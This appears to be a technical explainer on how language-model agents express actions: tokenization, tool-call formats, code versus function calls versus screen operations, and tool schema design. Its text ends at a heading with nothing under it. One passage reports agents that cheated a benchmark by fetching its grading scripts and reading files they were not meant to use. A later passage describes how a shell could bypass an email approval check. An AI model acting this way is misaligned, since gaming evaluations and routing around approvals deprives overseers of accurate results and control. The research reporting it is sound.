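# Discrete action vocabularies for language-model agents that act on external systems

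## How a language model's output becomes an action

A language model takes in text and produces text. A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that lets its output affect other systems, for instance by sending an email, editing a file or moving a robot arm. Engineers call this software the harness. An operation the harness performs on an outside system is an action, and the set of actions available at a given moment is the agent's action vocabulary. A shop's customer-service agent might have three actions: look up an order, issue a refund and send an email.

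Designers can connect a list of actions to a model in several ways. In most current agents, the model writes its choice as text and a program parses it. Some designs instead reserve a unit of the model's output (a token) for each action, and others attach a separate output layer that scores the actions directly.

### Tokens, logits and sampling

Language models process text as tokens, which are usually fragments of words. A program called the tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, so "unhappiness" might become "un" and "happiness" (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*). The fixed list of tokens a model can produce is its vocabulary. Roitman gives the usual size as 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, though some vocabularies exceed 200,000. Using single characters instead would turn every text into a very long sequence, and using whole words would require an enormous vocabulary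 that still failed on new words.

Most developers build the token list by byte-pair encoding. They start from single characters, merge the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new token, and repeat until the list is long enough. Common words end up as one token, but a tool name like `issue_refund` is probably split into several because it was rare in that text.

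At each step the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. A function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. In the notation of Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the probability of token $v$ given the text $s_t$ is

$$\pi(v \mid s_t) = \frac{\exp(z_{t,v}/\tau)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_{t,u}/\tau)}$$

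where $z_{t,v}$ is the logit of $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\tau$ is a setting called temperature. Suppose that only three tokens are in the running, with logits 5, 3 and 1. At temperature 1 their probabilities come to about 87%, 12% and 2%. At temperature 0.5 the first rises to 98%.

A sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The same process generates a sonnet or a command to issue a refund.

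### One refund, step by step

When a customer types "refund order 1182", the details of what happens next depend on the model. Companies mostly don't publish those details, but OpenAI (2025) published the full format for its open-weight gpt-oss models, which makes every stage visible.

The developer starts by describing the tools, meaning the functions of the shop's systems that the agent may call. Each description is a schema: a name, the arguments the tool takes, and their types. Software turns the schemas into text and places them in the prompt. For gpt-oss that text imitates the type declarations of a programming language:

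```
// Refunds a paid order in full.
type issue_refund = (_: {
  order_id: number,
  reason?: "damaged" | "late" | "unwanted",
}) => any;
```

A new tool is therefore, to the model, a few lines of text. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the guide for its commercial models, describes the same arrangement. The definitions go into the system message in a syntax the models have seen in training, and the developer pays for them as input tokens.

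Marker tokens are reserved vocabulary entries that indicate the transcript's structure instead of carrying meaning. The gpt-oss models have tokens that open a message, close it, and separate its header from its content, and a few more. Mistral AI's *Tool Calling* lists others that open and close the list of tools and the results. Reserving these tokens also helps guard against customers who try to forge a tool result.

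The model first generates a line or two of reasoning, on a channel that the customer shouldn't see, concluding that this calls for the refund tool. It then generates a new message, whose header names `functions.issue_refund` as the recipient and specifies JSON content, a common notation for structured data. The content is `{"order_id": 1182}`. The model ends with a marker, number 200012 in the vocabulary, which signals that the call is finished.

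Apart from the markers, all of this is ordinary text. The model generates the tool name, the braces and the order number one token at a time, using the same softmax and sampler as for any sentence. The call marker is identical for every tool, so it doesn't encode which tool the model chose. Sampling also treats the digits of an order number like any other tokens. If the model writes 1128 by mistake, the call is just as fluent but refunds the wrong customer. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, calls the technique in-band signalling because commands travel in the same stream as conversation.

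The call marker is also a stop signal. When it appears, the software that runs the model stops sampling, and a parser separates the header from the content, reads the name and converts the JSON into data. Developers who use a commercial service receive a name, a set of arguments and an identifier, without seeing these steps.

The harness then validates the call by checking that the tool exists and that the arguments fit its schema. If either check fails, the harness returns an error message, and the model usually tries again. Ronacher found that in some long sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote file edits with the right content but added made-up fields such as `requireUnique`, so the harness rejected the calls. Some systems prevent such errors by blocking invalid tokens during sampling.

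Then the harness executes the call, and ordinary program code contacts the payment system. The model has no part in this; according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it "never runs anything on its own". A mistake caught before the call is executed wastes only a few tokens, but afterwards money has already moved.

The payment system returns a result, and the harness adds it to the transcript as a message from the tool, perhaps `{"status": "refunded", "amount": 39.90}`. This message is called the observation. The harness then sends the whole transcript, including the tool definitions, the customer's request, the reasoning, the call and the result, back to the model, which starts generating again. The model may now call `send_email` to confirm the refund, or write a closing reply to the customer, which ends in a different marker. The harness repeats the cycle for as long as the output ends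 in a call. In Anthropic's service, the developer implements this cycle as a loop that runs while a field called the stop reason has the value "tool_use".

Many models can make several calls in one turn, and each call then carries an identifier that the matching result repeats. This works better for independent calls, such as two lookups, than for calls where one depends on the other's result, such as a refund and the email that reports its amount. Calls can also be asynchronous, meaning that the model continues before the result arrives, and the identifier links the late result to its call.

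### From WebGPT to current products

Researchers had language models act by writing text commands before commercial products offered this. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model had ten commands, including searching, following a link, scrolling and quoting a passage. Any other text counted as an invalid action, which used up a step and did nothing. The model didn't know the commands beforehand, so the team collected about 6,000 human demonstrations. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used a handful of examples in the prompt instead of training, and let the model write free-form thoughts between actions. On two knowledge tasks, the thoughts added only about two percentage points over acting alone. On ALFWorld, a household text game, the method beat trained systems by 34 percentage points. *Toolformer*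 (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to decide which tools to call, when, and with what arguments, starting from a few demonstrations per tool. Commercial function calling arrived in 2023, and OpenAI's models from 6 November 2023 could request several functions at once. In 2024 OpenAI added a strict setting that makes the arguments follow the schema.

Current products keep this design. With GPT-6 Astra, the developer sends a list of tools with the prompt, receives a call, runs it, sends back the output, and then receives either a final reply or more calls. OpenAI lets the developer leave the choice to the model, require at least one call, force a particular function, or forbid calls. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, where the developer does not see the loop.

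Anthropic also publishes schemas for a few common jobs, such as running shell commands and editing files. It reports that Claude calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing, because Claude was trained on thousands of successful runs that used those exact signatures. A model can learn to use a new tool from its description, but it may use a familiar schema more reliably than an unfamiliar one with the same meaning.

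The company's rule of thumb is that developers should use a tool call rather than write a pattern-matching rule to extract a decision from a model's prose. This is sound advice for most software. A tool call still has to be parsed, but the vendor handles the parsing and has trained the model on the format that the parser expects.

### The agent as a policy, and two meanings of "action"

Formally, an agent is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability based on the agent's history. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, writes the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ contains all earlier observations, actions and rewards. The policy uses the history because the agent can't see the true state of the world. The shop's agent, for example, can see what the order lookup returned but not what is in the warehouse. In a language-model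 agent, the model is the policy and the transcript serves as the history.

Much research on agents uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and receives a numerical reward for the result. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the outputs that led to higher rewards.

In this literature, "action" has two meanings, and papers switch between them. Yang and colleagues treat the next token as the action. The state is the text so far, and the effect of an action is trivial because the token is just appended to the text. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, divide an agent's output into text, which doesn't change the outside world, and operations, which either fetch information or change something. The effect of an operation is uncertain, since a payment, for example, may fail.

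A refund call of thirty tokens is thirty actions if each token counts as an action, and one if the whole command does. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects the two levels at the end of the command, since the environment executes a command only when it is complete. Rewards therefore belong to whole commands as well. The first twenty-nine tokens change only the transcript, but they still have to be right. If each of the thirty tokens had a 99% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole call would be right about 74% of the time. Real calls do better because braces and field names are close to certain, so the risk is mostly in the few tokens that specify the choice.

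For anyone who has to answer for an agent, the operation is the sense that counts, and it is what "action" ordinarily means when people talk about agents. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) gives the relation between the levels in one line: the set of actions is a subset of all the texts the model could write. Many texts can stand for one action, for example the same JSON with and without a space, or the same call after different reasoning. The probability that the agent performs action $a$ is therefore a sum over all of them:

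$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_{y\,:\,\mathrm{parse}(y)=a} P(y \mid h)$$

Nobody can compute this sum in full, because the possible lines of reasoning are endless. To find out how likely the agent was to refund order 1182, a developer has to either run it many times and count the refunds or restrict its output to a few possible texts.

### Finite names, open arguments

A call has two parts, and they differ in kind. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a training recipe from the Chinese company Kuaishou, defines a tool call as a pair: a function $f$ from a finite list $f_1, \dots, f_K$, and arguments that suit that function. The probability of the call factors accordingly:

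$$\pi(f, \mathrm{args} \mid h) = P(f \mid h)\,\prod_{j=1}^{m} P(\mathrm{arg}_j \mid h, f, \mathrm{arg}_{<j})$$

The model generates the action's name first, then each argument based on the name and the arguments before it. The name is chosen from a list of options, but the arguments may not be. A short email is about fifty tokens long, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{250}$ strings of that length, which is too many to list or to give each its own slot in an output layer.

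Some arguments, like the names, must come from a fixed list. The reason for the refund in the schema above has three permitted values, and WebGPT's scroll commands took 1, 2 or 3. Developers can also remove an argument altogether. If the program already knows the order number from an earlier menu, OpenAI advises developers to offer a refund function with no arguments and let code supply the number. The refund is then a single discrete choice, and the model can no longer write an order number such as 1128.

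At the other extreme, a tool can accept any string. OpenAI's custom tools do this, and one of OpenAI's examples takes arbitrary Python code. *Klear-AgentForge* builds its coding agent on the harness mini-swe-agent, which offers a single tool, a command line. The action vocabulary has only one name, but the agent can do nearly anything a computer can do. The number of names is therefore a poor guide to what an agent might do, and a method that only improves the choice of name helps little with such an agent.

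### Three ways to express a choice

The refund trace shows the first method, parsed text, in which the model writes the action in its normal vocabulary and software reads it. WebGPT, ReAct and the commercial services all use this method. It is convenient because a new tool needs only a new description in the prompt, and the model generates names and open arguments by the same process. But the model can misspell an action, and Yang and colleagues point out that with the full vocabulary available, producing valid calls depends entirely on the training reward. The model also has to generate several tokens, and a parser has to read them, before the action is carried out.

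A designer can instead give each action its own token. `issue_refund` then becomes one new vocabulary entry with its own logit, and the model chooses the tool in one softmax step. The model can't misspell the name, and the softmax gives the probability of the choice at that step as a single number. The model still has to write any open arguments as text afterwards. It also has to learn what the new token means through training, whereas it already knows something about the words in a spelled-out name.

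The third way bypasses the vocabulary by using a decision head, an output layer that takes the model's internal representation of the situation and returns a score for each available action, three scores in the case of the shop. Roitman describes two recent systems that take a similar approach. Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, returns probabilities over a set of typed options, and its training rewards probabilities that match how often the system is right. CLM, an open-source model, learns from pairs of situations and actions to give matching pairs a high score. It decides quickly because a program can store its representations of the actions and reuse them. A decision head can pick `send_email` and give it a probability, but it can't write the email, so a designer has to pair it with a model that generates text or limit it to actions whose arguments ordinary code can fill in.

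## Choosing between function calls, code and screen operations

A designer has to decide what an agent's actions are before deciding how the model should express them. Most current agents call named functions, write programs that the harness runs, or operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. These methods differ in how much a single action can do. A screen action might be one click, a function call might issue one refund, and a program might issue forty.

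### Three action lists

Named functions look like the shop's refund tool, but a working agent usually has more of them. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) wrote a list of 60 functions for agents in a simulated software company. Nine operate the chat program, including `rocketchat_search_users` and `rocketchat_send_direct_message`. Fifteen handle shared files, nineteen the code repository, eleven the project tracker, and six the agent's own workspace. An agent with this list can delete a shared file with `owncloud_delete_file`, but it can't rename a chat channel because the list has no function for that.

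With code, the list shrinks to one or two names, such as `bash` for the shell (the computer's command line) or `exec_py`, from one of OpenAI's examples, for Python. The agent's options then depend on what the machine has installed and can reach. The shell commands that Mak and colleagues sorted include `ls`, `find` and `rm` for files, `grep` and `sort` for text, `curl` for web requests, `git` for version control, and `python` for other tasks. In the software company, 94% of shell calls combined operations, for instance by feeding one command's output into the next, and the median call contained four commands.

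Programmatic tool calling is a restricted form of acting through code. The model writes a program, but the program can affect the outside world only through a fixed list of functions. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer it.

Screen operations are a short list of actions a person can take at a computer. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* defines seventeen, and OpenAI defines nine.

| Purpose | Anthropic | OpenAI |
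|---|---|---|
| See the screen | `screenshot`, `zoom`, `cursor_position` | `screenshot` |
| Click | `left_click`, `right_click`, `middle_click`, `double_click`, `triple_click` | `click`, `double_click` |
| Move and drag | `mouse_move`, `left_click_drag`, `left_mouse_down`, `left_mouse_up` | `move`, `drag` |
| Use the keyboard | `type`, `key`, `hold_key` | `keypress`, `type` |
| Scroll and wait | `scroll`, `wait` | `scroll`, `wait` |

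Google's computer-use model returns a function call, such as a click at a given point, while some research designs reserve tokens for screen movements instead. There are few function names, but a click takes a pair of pixel coordinates, so a screen of 1280 by 720 pixels allows 921,600 different left clicks. The coordinates refer to the screenshot the model received. If the harness shrank the screenshot to save tokens, it has to scale the coordinates back up, or every click will miss in the same direction.

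Both companies let the model return several screen operations at once, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot. Anthropic tells developers to run them in order and stop at the first failure, because the typed text goes wherever the click put the cursor.

### One task in all three forms

Suppose a bookkeeping system holds 200 invoices, and a manager asks an agent to check them all and send reminders for the three largest overdue ones. The agent has three functions: `list_invoices` returns the invoice numbers, `get_invoice` returns one invoice, and `send_email` sends a message.

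With function calls, the agent lists the invoices once, reads 200 of them and sends three emails, which makes 204 calls. At one call per turn, the model runs 205 times, including the closing reply. At 300 tokens each, the invoices add 60,000 tokens to the transcript. The harness sends the whole transcript back at every turn, so the model processes about six million tokens of invoice text in total. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper, but the invoices still take up space in the transcript. The model also has to find the three largest invoices by reading them, without a sorting function.

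Making many calls in one turn eliminates most turns, but models differ in how many calls they can reliably make at once. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 tasks that needed more and more calls in a single response. It made every call on all tasks needing up to 70, on 75% of tasks needing 72, and on none needing 100. GPT-5.6 Sol still made every call at 100. Splitting the 200 lookups into three batches would keep Sonnet 5 within its limit and bring the job down to six model runs, but all 60,000 tokens would still enter the transcript.

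An agent that writes code can do the whole job with one program. This listing omits the lines that set today's date and the wording of the reminder:

```python
invoices = [get_invoice(i) for i in list_invoices()]
late = [v for v in invoices if not v["paid"] and v["due"] < today]
late.sort(key=lambda v: v["amount"], reverse=True)
for v in late[:3]:
    send_email(v["email"], reminder(v))
    print(v["id"], v["amount"])
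```

The program still sends 204 requests to the bookkeeping and mail systems, but the model runs only twice, once to write the program and once to reply to the manager. The invoices stay in the program's memory, and the model receives three printed lines. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) calls this "context-decoupled" execution. Its example is a data file of several gigabytes, too large to fit into a transcript, that a short script can summarise.

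Keeping the data away from the model can cause mistakes. If one of the three invoices has a note saying that the customer disputes the charge, a model that read the invoice would probably notice, but the program sends the reminder anyway. The program also depends on details that the model may have to guess. If `get_invoice` returns amounts as text, the sort is alphabetical and puts "980.00" above "12400.00". The program then sends three reminders to the wrong customers without raising an error.

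A mixed design avoids part of this problem. The program selects the three invoices and prints them in full, and the model then writes three emails as ordinary function calls. This takes three model runs, and the model reads the full invoices before it contacts the customers.

On a screen, the number of steps depends on the bookkeeping software. If the invoice page has an "overdue" filter and a sortable amount column, the agent takes a screenshot, clicks the filter and the column heading, and takes another screenshot. For each of the top three invoices, it then clicks the row, takes a screenshot to check the details, clicks "Send reminder" and takes a screenshot to check the result. This takes 16 operations, including eight screenshots. A 1280 by 720 screenshot uses 1,196 tokens under Anthropic's formula of one token per block of 28 by 28 pixels, so the eight images use about 9,600. If the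 page has no filter and shows amounts only after a click, the agent has to open all 200 invoices.

| Form | Actions | Model runs, with reply | What enters the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls, one per turn | 204 | 205 | 200 invoices, 60,000 tokens |
| Function calls in batches of up to 70 | 204 | 6 | 200 invoices, 60,000 tokens |
| One program | 1 | 2 | 3 printed lines |
| Program to select, function calls to send | 4 | 3 | 3 invoices |
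| Screen with filter and sorting | 16 | 9 | 8 screenshots, about 9,600 tokens |
| Screen, opening every invoice | over 600 | over 200 | over 200 screenshots, about 240,000 tokens |

Screen operations do well in the fifth row because the bookkeeping software's programmers have already written the filter and the sort. If `list_invoices` could also filter and sort, four function calls would be enough. But somebody has to foresee the need and write that function, whereas an agent that writes code can do its own sorting.

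### Experiments with code as the action

CodeAct, a 2024 system by Wang and colleagues, had the agent act by writing executable Python instead of structured calls. Patel and colleagues report that it achieved up to 20% higher success with 30% fewer turns on tasks that needed several tools, with the largest gains where calls were independent or built on one another. Models have changed a great deal since then, and several groups have repeated the comparison in 2026.

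Patel and colleagues tested 14 models on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether a model picks the right functions and arguments. Each model did the tasks once with ordinary JSON calls and once by writing a Python script. Eleven models did at least as well with scripts. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% to 82.8%, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 84.8%. The average over all 14 models fell from 78.6% to 77.0% because the other three did very badly with scripts. GPT-4o, for example, dropped from 81.9% to 55.0%. These three kept writing the two characters `\n` where the script needed a real line break, so any script longer than one line failed. Without these three models, the averages are 78.0% for JSON and 82.3% for scripts.

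The paper's conclusion that newer generations of models handle code better is only roughly right. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the three models that failed, came out seven months after GPT-5 nano, which wrote its line breaks correctly. A designer should test the particular model rather than rely on its release date.

The functions in this test were also stand-ins that returned their own arguments. In a task where one call needed another's result, the script-writing models worked out the intermediate value themselves. One computed a circle's circumference in Python and passed it to the next function. The test therefore measures whether a model can write correct calls in code, but not whether it can handle real results it hasn't seen, as the invoice program must.

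*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) compared plain tool calls with scripts. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for describing outside services' tools to agents. Rai built twelve mock services with 42 tools, wrote tasks such as totalling invoices or acting on a condition, and judged success by the state of the services afterwards. Three open-weight models each attempted 119 tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 86% with plain calls, using about 26,600 tokens per task, and on 99% with scripts, using about 4,400. Scripts raised Nemotron-3-Nano's success rate from 36% to 56% with a tenth of the tokens. Gemma-4-26B used 70% fewer tokens with scripts, but its success rate rose only from 87% to 89%.

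Part of that saving came from loading fewer tool descriptions rather than from using code. The plain agent had all the descriptions in its prompt, while the script-writing agent looked up the ones it needed. Rai also tested both kinds of agent with a small model choosing the relevant tools beforehand. Scripts still used 62% to 72% fewer tokens than calls, so most of the saving seems to come from keeping results out of the transcript.

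Rai's scripts also had the advantage of tool descriptions that specified what each function returns, including the fields, their types and whether they come in a list. When Rai removed these notes and reran the tasks, Qwen still succeeded on 98%, but Gemma fell to 66% and Nemotron to 16%, both well below their results with plain calls. The invoice amounts stored as text posed the same problem. A model that makes one call at a time can adapt to the format of the first result, but a model that writes the whole program in advance needs that information beforehand. Function descriptions often specify only the arguments, so a team that moves from calls to code should document the return values first.

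### A shell against a list of functions

An agent with a shell can do far more than one limited to calling listed functions. Mak and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tried to measure how much difference this makes in office work. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 174 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company, and 480 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. They changed the available actions but kept the model, task text and stopping rules the same. The scores are percentages and include partial credit.

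| Actions available | Company, Opus 4.8 | Company, GPT-5.5 | Professional, Opus 4.8 | Professional, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions only | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Programs limited to those functions | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Shell only | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Shell and functions | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |

The shell outperformed both set-ups without one in every comparison. On the company tasks, Opus used 264,000 tokens per task with the shell, at an estimated cost of $0.37, and 945,000 with functions, at $1.20. Adding the functions to the shell brought no measurable gain.

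The shell probably led mainly because it could do more than the functions allowed. In the second row of the table, programs limited to the functions used fewer tokens than separate calls but scored about the same, apart from Opus on the company tasks. If writing code were itself the advantage, these programs should have scored much better. Mak and colleagues had written the function list for the company themselves, and it didn't cover everything a shell could reach. When they encouraged agents to save scripts for reuse, some of the scripts did things that no function offered, such as reading text out of scanned PDFs.

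Familiarity may also matter, since developers train frontier models heavily on shell commands. On the company tasks, only 65% of the restricted programs ran successfully, compared with 92% of shell calls. These programs were also a weak test of what code is good at, since the median one made two function calls per run, whereas the invoice program makes 204.

During development, some shell agents fetched the benchmark's grading scripts from the internet and extracted the answers, and others read the simulated coworkers' files instead of asking the coworkers. Mak and colleagues blocked both routes before the runs they report. An agent limited to the 60 functions would have found this kind of cheating much harder, because none of the functions opens an arbitrary web page.

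Comparisons between forms of action also depend on the harness. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP tools with the command line on one software task, across seven harnesses and five models. In one harness, the model GLM-5.2 used about 260,000 tokens with MCP tools and 278,000, or 7% more, with the command line. In another harness, the same model used 46,000 tokens with MCP tools. The study covers only one task, but it suggests that a designer could easily blame the form of action for tokens wasted by the harness.

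### Actions for editing code

Programmers think in functions and classes, but shells and text editors work on characters. SWE-agent, a 2024 system for fixing software bugs, gave the model specialised tools for reading and editing files, based on the argument that a model needs an "agent-computer interface", a set of commands designed for it rather than for a person. Its successor, mini-SWE-agent, instead gives the model only a shell.

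*CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) went further in SWE-agent's direction. Agents commonly edit a file by string replacement, in which the model writes out the exact old text and then the new text. The edit fails if the old text differs from the file by a single space or occurs there more than once. This method also wastes tokens. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to reproduce about 44 lines just to delete them.

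CODESTRUCT replaces this with two actions on named parts of a program. It parses each file into a syntax tree, a structure that records where every class, function and method begins and ends. The agent can then refer to a method by name, such as `User.load`, wherever it is in the file.

The first action, `readCode`, takes a file or folder and, for a file, optionally the name of a function or class. If given a name, it returns the complete function or class. Without a name, it returns the whole file if the file is short (the paper suggests a limit of 10,000 characters), and otherwise a summary listing its functions and classes. For a folder, it lists the files. Names can be approximate, so `guf` finds `get_user_file`. The matching uses fixed rules, not a model.

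The second action, `editCode`, takes a file, a name and an operation (insert, replace or remove). The software finds the named part in the tree, adjusts the indentation of the new code, makes the change and checks the syntax of the result. If the syntax is wrong, it rejects the edit and leaves the file unchanged. The check covers only syntax, so an accepted edit may still be a bad idea.

Kim and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python projects. The comparison agent was SWE-agent with text editing and a map of the files and functions in each project. Both agents had the same prompts, and none of the six models had been trained on the new actions.

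| Model | Bugs fixed, text edits | Bugs fixed, CODESTRUCT | Input tokens | Model calls | Failed edits per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 67.2% | −19% | −1% | 0.85 → 0.10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 60.4% | 62.0% | −32% | −20% | 1.13 → 0.25 |
| GPT-5 nano | 19.6% | 40.4% | +41% | +13% | 0.91 → 1.09 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 61.2% | 66.2% | −12% | +20% | 0.91 → 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 16.0% | −17% | −3% | 13.0 → 10.2 |
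| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 13.0% | −38% | −6% | 14.2 → 12.0 |

Strong models mostly gain efficiency. GPT-5 fixed six more bugs out of 500, a difference that another run might reverse, but it cost 20% less and made about an eighth as many failed edits. Qwen3-Coder is an exception, fixing 25 more bugs but using more model calls and producing 45% more output.

GPT-5 nano shows the largest effect. With text edits, it produced no change for 233 of the 500 bugs, compared with only 36 with CODESTRUCT. It made more failed edits with CODESTRUCT because it continued after failures. Evidently the model was able to fix many of these bugs, but its text edits weren't accepted. Qwen3-8B also left fewer bugs without a change (138 instead of 179), but it fixed no more bugs than before because the changes themselves were wrong.

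It is less clear why text edits fail so often. Kim and colleagues attribute the failures to mismatched and repeated strings, but they found neither error when they searched the logs for them.

They also removed each action in turn. Without `editCode`, GPT-5 mini fixed 60.6% of the bugs instead of 62.0%, but cost 39% more. Removing `readCode` hurt the results more, and showed that having only part of a well-designed set of actions can be worse than having none of it. Qwen3-32B fixed 8.2% of the bugs without `readCode`, compared with 14.8% with text tools alone. On the bugs it could no longer fix, it made nearly eight times as many string replacements and usually ran out of context.

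All six models improved on a second benchmark, which consists of 135 conversations with programmers in seven languages, but for four of them the gain was a single conversation. The main arguments for CODESTRUCT are the savings and the improvement in models that were struggling with the format.

### Matching the form to the job

Function calls work best when there are few actions and each one matters. A call such as `issue_refund` with an order number specifies exactly what will happen before the harness runs it, so ordinary code can check the amount against a limit, request a person's approval and log it. Function calls also suit decisions that depend on reading each result, such as whether a customer's complaint deserves a refund. They work badly with large amounts of data and can't handle anything the designer didn't foresee. In Mak and colleagues' company, agents with only functions failed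 mainly because they delivered incomplete work or couldn't access something they needed.

Code suits jobs with many items and a rule that a programmer could write down, such as filtering, joining or adding up records. In Patel and colleagues' test, scripts used more tokens than JSON calls until a task needed about 26 independent calls, because the instructions for writing scripts lengthen the prompt.

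Code is also harder to check than a function call. A reviewer can understand a refund call at a glance but has to reason about a script, which may behave differently on data nobody has looked at. Programmatic tool calling makes checking easier because every outside effect still goes through a listed function, where the harness can inspect it. A general shell has no such checkpoint, so it needs other safeguards to contain it. Mak and colleagues recommend the shell where a company can isolate the machine, and programs that call approved functions where security rules require a fixed list.

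Programs can also fail halfway. In the workflow that Felendler and colleagues describe, the model receives the error, revises the program and runs it again. If the invoice program crashed after its second email, the new run might remind two customers twice. This is another reason to let the program do the selecting and leave the sending to separate calls.

The advantage of screen operations is that they work with software an agent can't control any other way, such as an old accounting program or a supplier's website. In other respects, they are the weakest of the three. Anthropic warns that Claude may get coordinates wrong, may be too slow for work where speed matters, and may need several attempts at complex spreadsheet tasks.

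Screen operations are also difficult to check, since a click at (405, 157) might open a menu or delete an account, depending on what is there. In a sample program from OpenAI, the harness looks up where the one permitted button is on the page before each click and refuses any click outside it. It repeats the check just before clicking, in case the page has moved. OpenAI's browser tools avoid the problem by giving the model a list of labelled elements, so it clicks on "save" instead of a pair of coordinates.

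Training affects how well a model uses function calls, code and screen operations. Anthropic builds the definitions of its screen actions into the model, so developers can switch actions off but can't redefine them. A model has no such training on a new function or editing command. CODESTRUCT suggests that a clear design can make up for this, although the smallest models had trouble writing the new edits correctly.

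The forms can also be combined. For operating a screen with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends that the model write a Python script that clicks and types, with loops and conditions where needed, instead of using OpenAI's list of nine actions. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) gave named functions to models that operate a desktop, and most of the models became more accurate and needed fewer steps.

But every added form uses tokens and may not improve results. When Mak and colleagues gave Opus both the shell and the functions for the company tasks, it used more than twice as many tokens as with the shell alone and scored slightly lower. A second form can also let the agent bypass the checks on the first. If the harness holds every `send_email` call for approval but the agent also has a shell with access to the mail server, it can send the same email with `curl` without approval.

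## Defining actions and offering many of them

A model has only a function's definition to work from, so the wording matters. OpenAI suggests an "intern test", in which the developer checks whether a person could use the function correctly from its definition alone. If the person would have questions, the definition should include the answers.

### One definition, rewritten

Suppose the shop's programmers wrote this in a hurry:

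```json
{
  "name": "process_order",
  "description": "Processes an order refund.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order": {"type": "string"},
      "full": {"type": "boolean"},
      "partial": {"type": "boolean"},
      "amount": {"type": "number"},
      "reason": {"type": "string"}
    }
  }
}
```

A better version looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "orders_issue_refund",
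  "description": "Refunds a paid order, in full or in part, to the card the customer used. Use it when the customer wants money back and orders_lookup shows that the order has shipped. If it has not shipped, use orders_cancel instead. Refunds are final. Returns the amount refunded. Does not notify the customer.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "integer",
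        "description": "Order number from orders_lookup, such as 1182. Not the customer number."
      },
      "amount_cents": {
        "type": ["integer", "null"],
        "description": "Amount in cents: 3990 means 39.90 euros. Use null to refund the whole order."
      },
      "reason": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["damaged", "late", "unwanted", "other"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
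    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The old name could refer to packing an order, charging for it or refunding it. The new name specifies a refund, and its prefix distinguishes it from refunds in other systems, such as one for subscriptions. Anthropic's *Define tools* recommends such prefixes for any agent that works with several services.

The description has grown from one sentence to six. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and asks for at least three or four sentences, including when not to use the tool and what it doesn't return. The sentence about `orders_cancel` distinguishes two tools that a model could easily confuse. Without the description's last sentence, the model might assume the payment system emails the customer, and so never send a confirmation.

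`order` became `order_id` because a model could reasonably put a product name or a customer number in a field called `order`. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* likewise recommends `user_id` over `user`.

The two true-or-false arguments allowed four combinations, of which only two made sense. A call could request both a full and a partial refund, or a full refund of 10 euros. OpenAI advises choosing types that make such contradictions impossible to write. A single amount argument does this, with null meaning the whole order. Including the unit in the argument's name also helps. If the model still writes 39.90, the harness rejects the call because the amount must be an integer.

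If the model entered refund reasons as free text, they would soon include "broken", "arrived damaged" and "damage", and somebody would have to sort them. The fixed list prevents this, but it needs the value "other". A refund for a double charge fits none of the remaining three reasons, so without "other" the model would have to record a false one.

Finally, the original schema had no required arguments, so a call with no arguments was valid. The last two lines of the new schema require all three arguments and disallow any others.

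A schema can't express every convention. In Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a function for support tickets takes a due date as a string, which leaves open whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". The schema also doesn't indicate that a critical ticket should include the reporter's contact details. Developers can show these conventions by adding sample calls to the definition. In Anthropic's internal tests, sample calls raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%. Each sample adds about 20 to 50 tokens for a simple call and 100 to 200 for a complex one. OpenAI warns that examples may make reasoning models perform worse, so a team should compare results with and without them.

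### Results and error messages

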